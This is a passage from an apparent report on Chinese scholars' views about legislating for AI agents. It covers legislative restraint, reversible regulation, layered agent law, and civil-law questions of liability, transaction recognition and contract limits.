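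Zhou was also sceptical of using legislation to promote the AI industry. This view differs somewhat from Zhang Linghan's, and from that of people who mainly want safety rules. Zhou still wanted AI legislation to go ahead in a rational spirit, and made a modest case for law that follows the way the technology actually develops.

Other speakers were cautious too. Wang Linghao of Zhejiang University's law school argued for restraint in legislating, four months before that university's own draft law appeared. Yao Xu of Fudan wanted small, quick steps that regulators could reverse. This approach suits a ministry notice better than a statute, which the legislature can't easily reverse. Huang Daoli, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, was more open to dedicated legislation on agents, but wanted it to complement existing law in layers. Huang also proposed pairing an agent's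 technical identity with rules on who is legally responsible for its acts.

Several of the questions were old ones from civil law. Long Weiqiu of Beihang University wanted to clarify the legal attributes of agents and to separate liability for agents from liability for the large models they run on. If an agent books the wrong flight, for example, the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in how another company connected the model to the airline. Liu Yun of Tsinghua University asked for rules on recognising transactions and on the legal effect of what several agents do together. Lin Huanmin wanted clearer limits on what agents that make contracts may lawfully do, and better remedies for users. Either a comprehensive law or a few new articles in the Civil Code could answer such questions.
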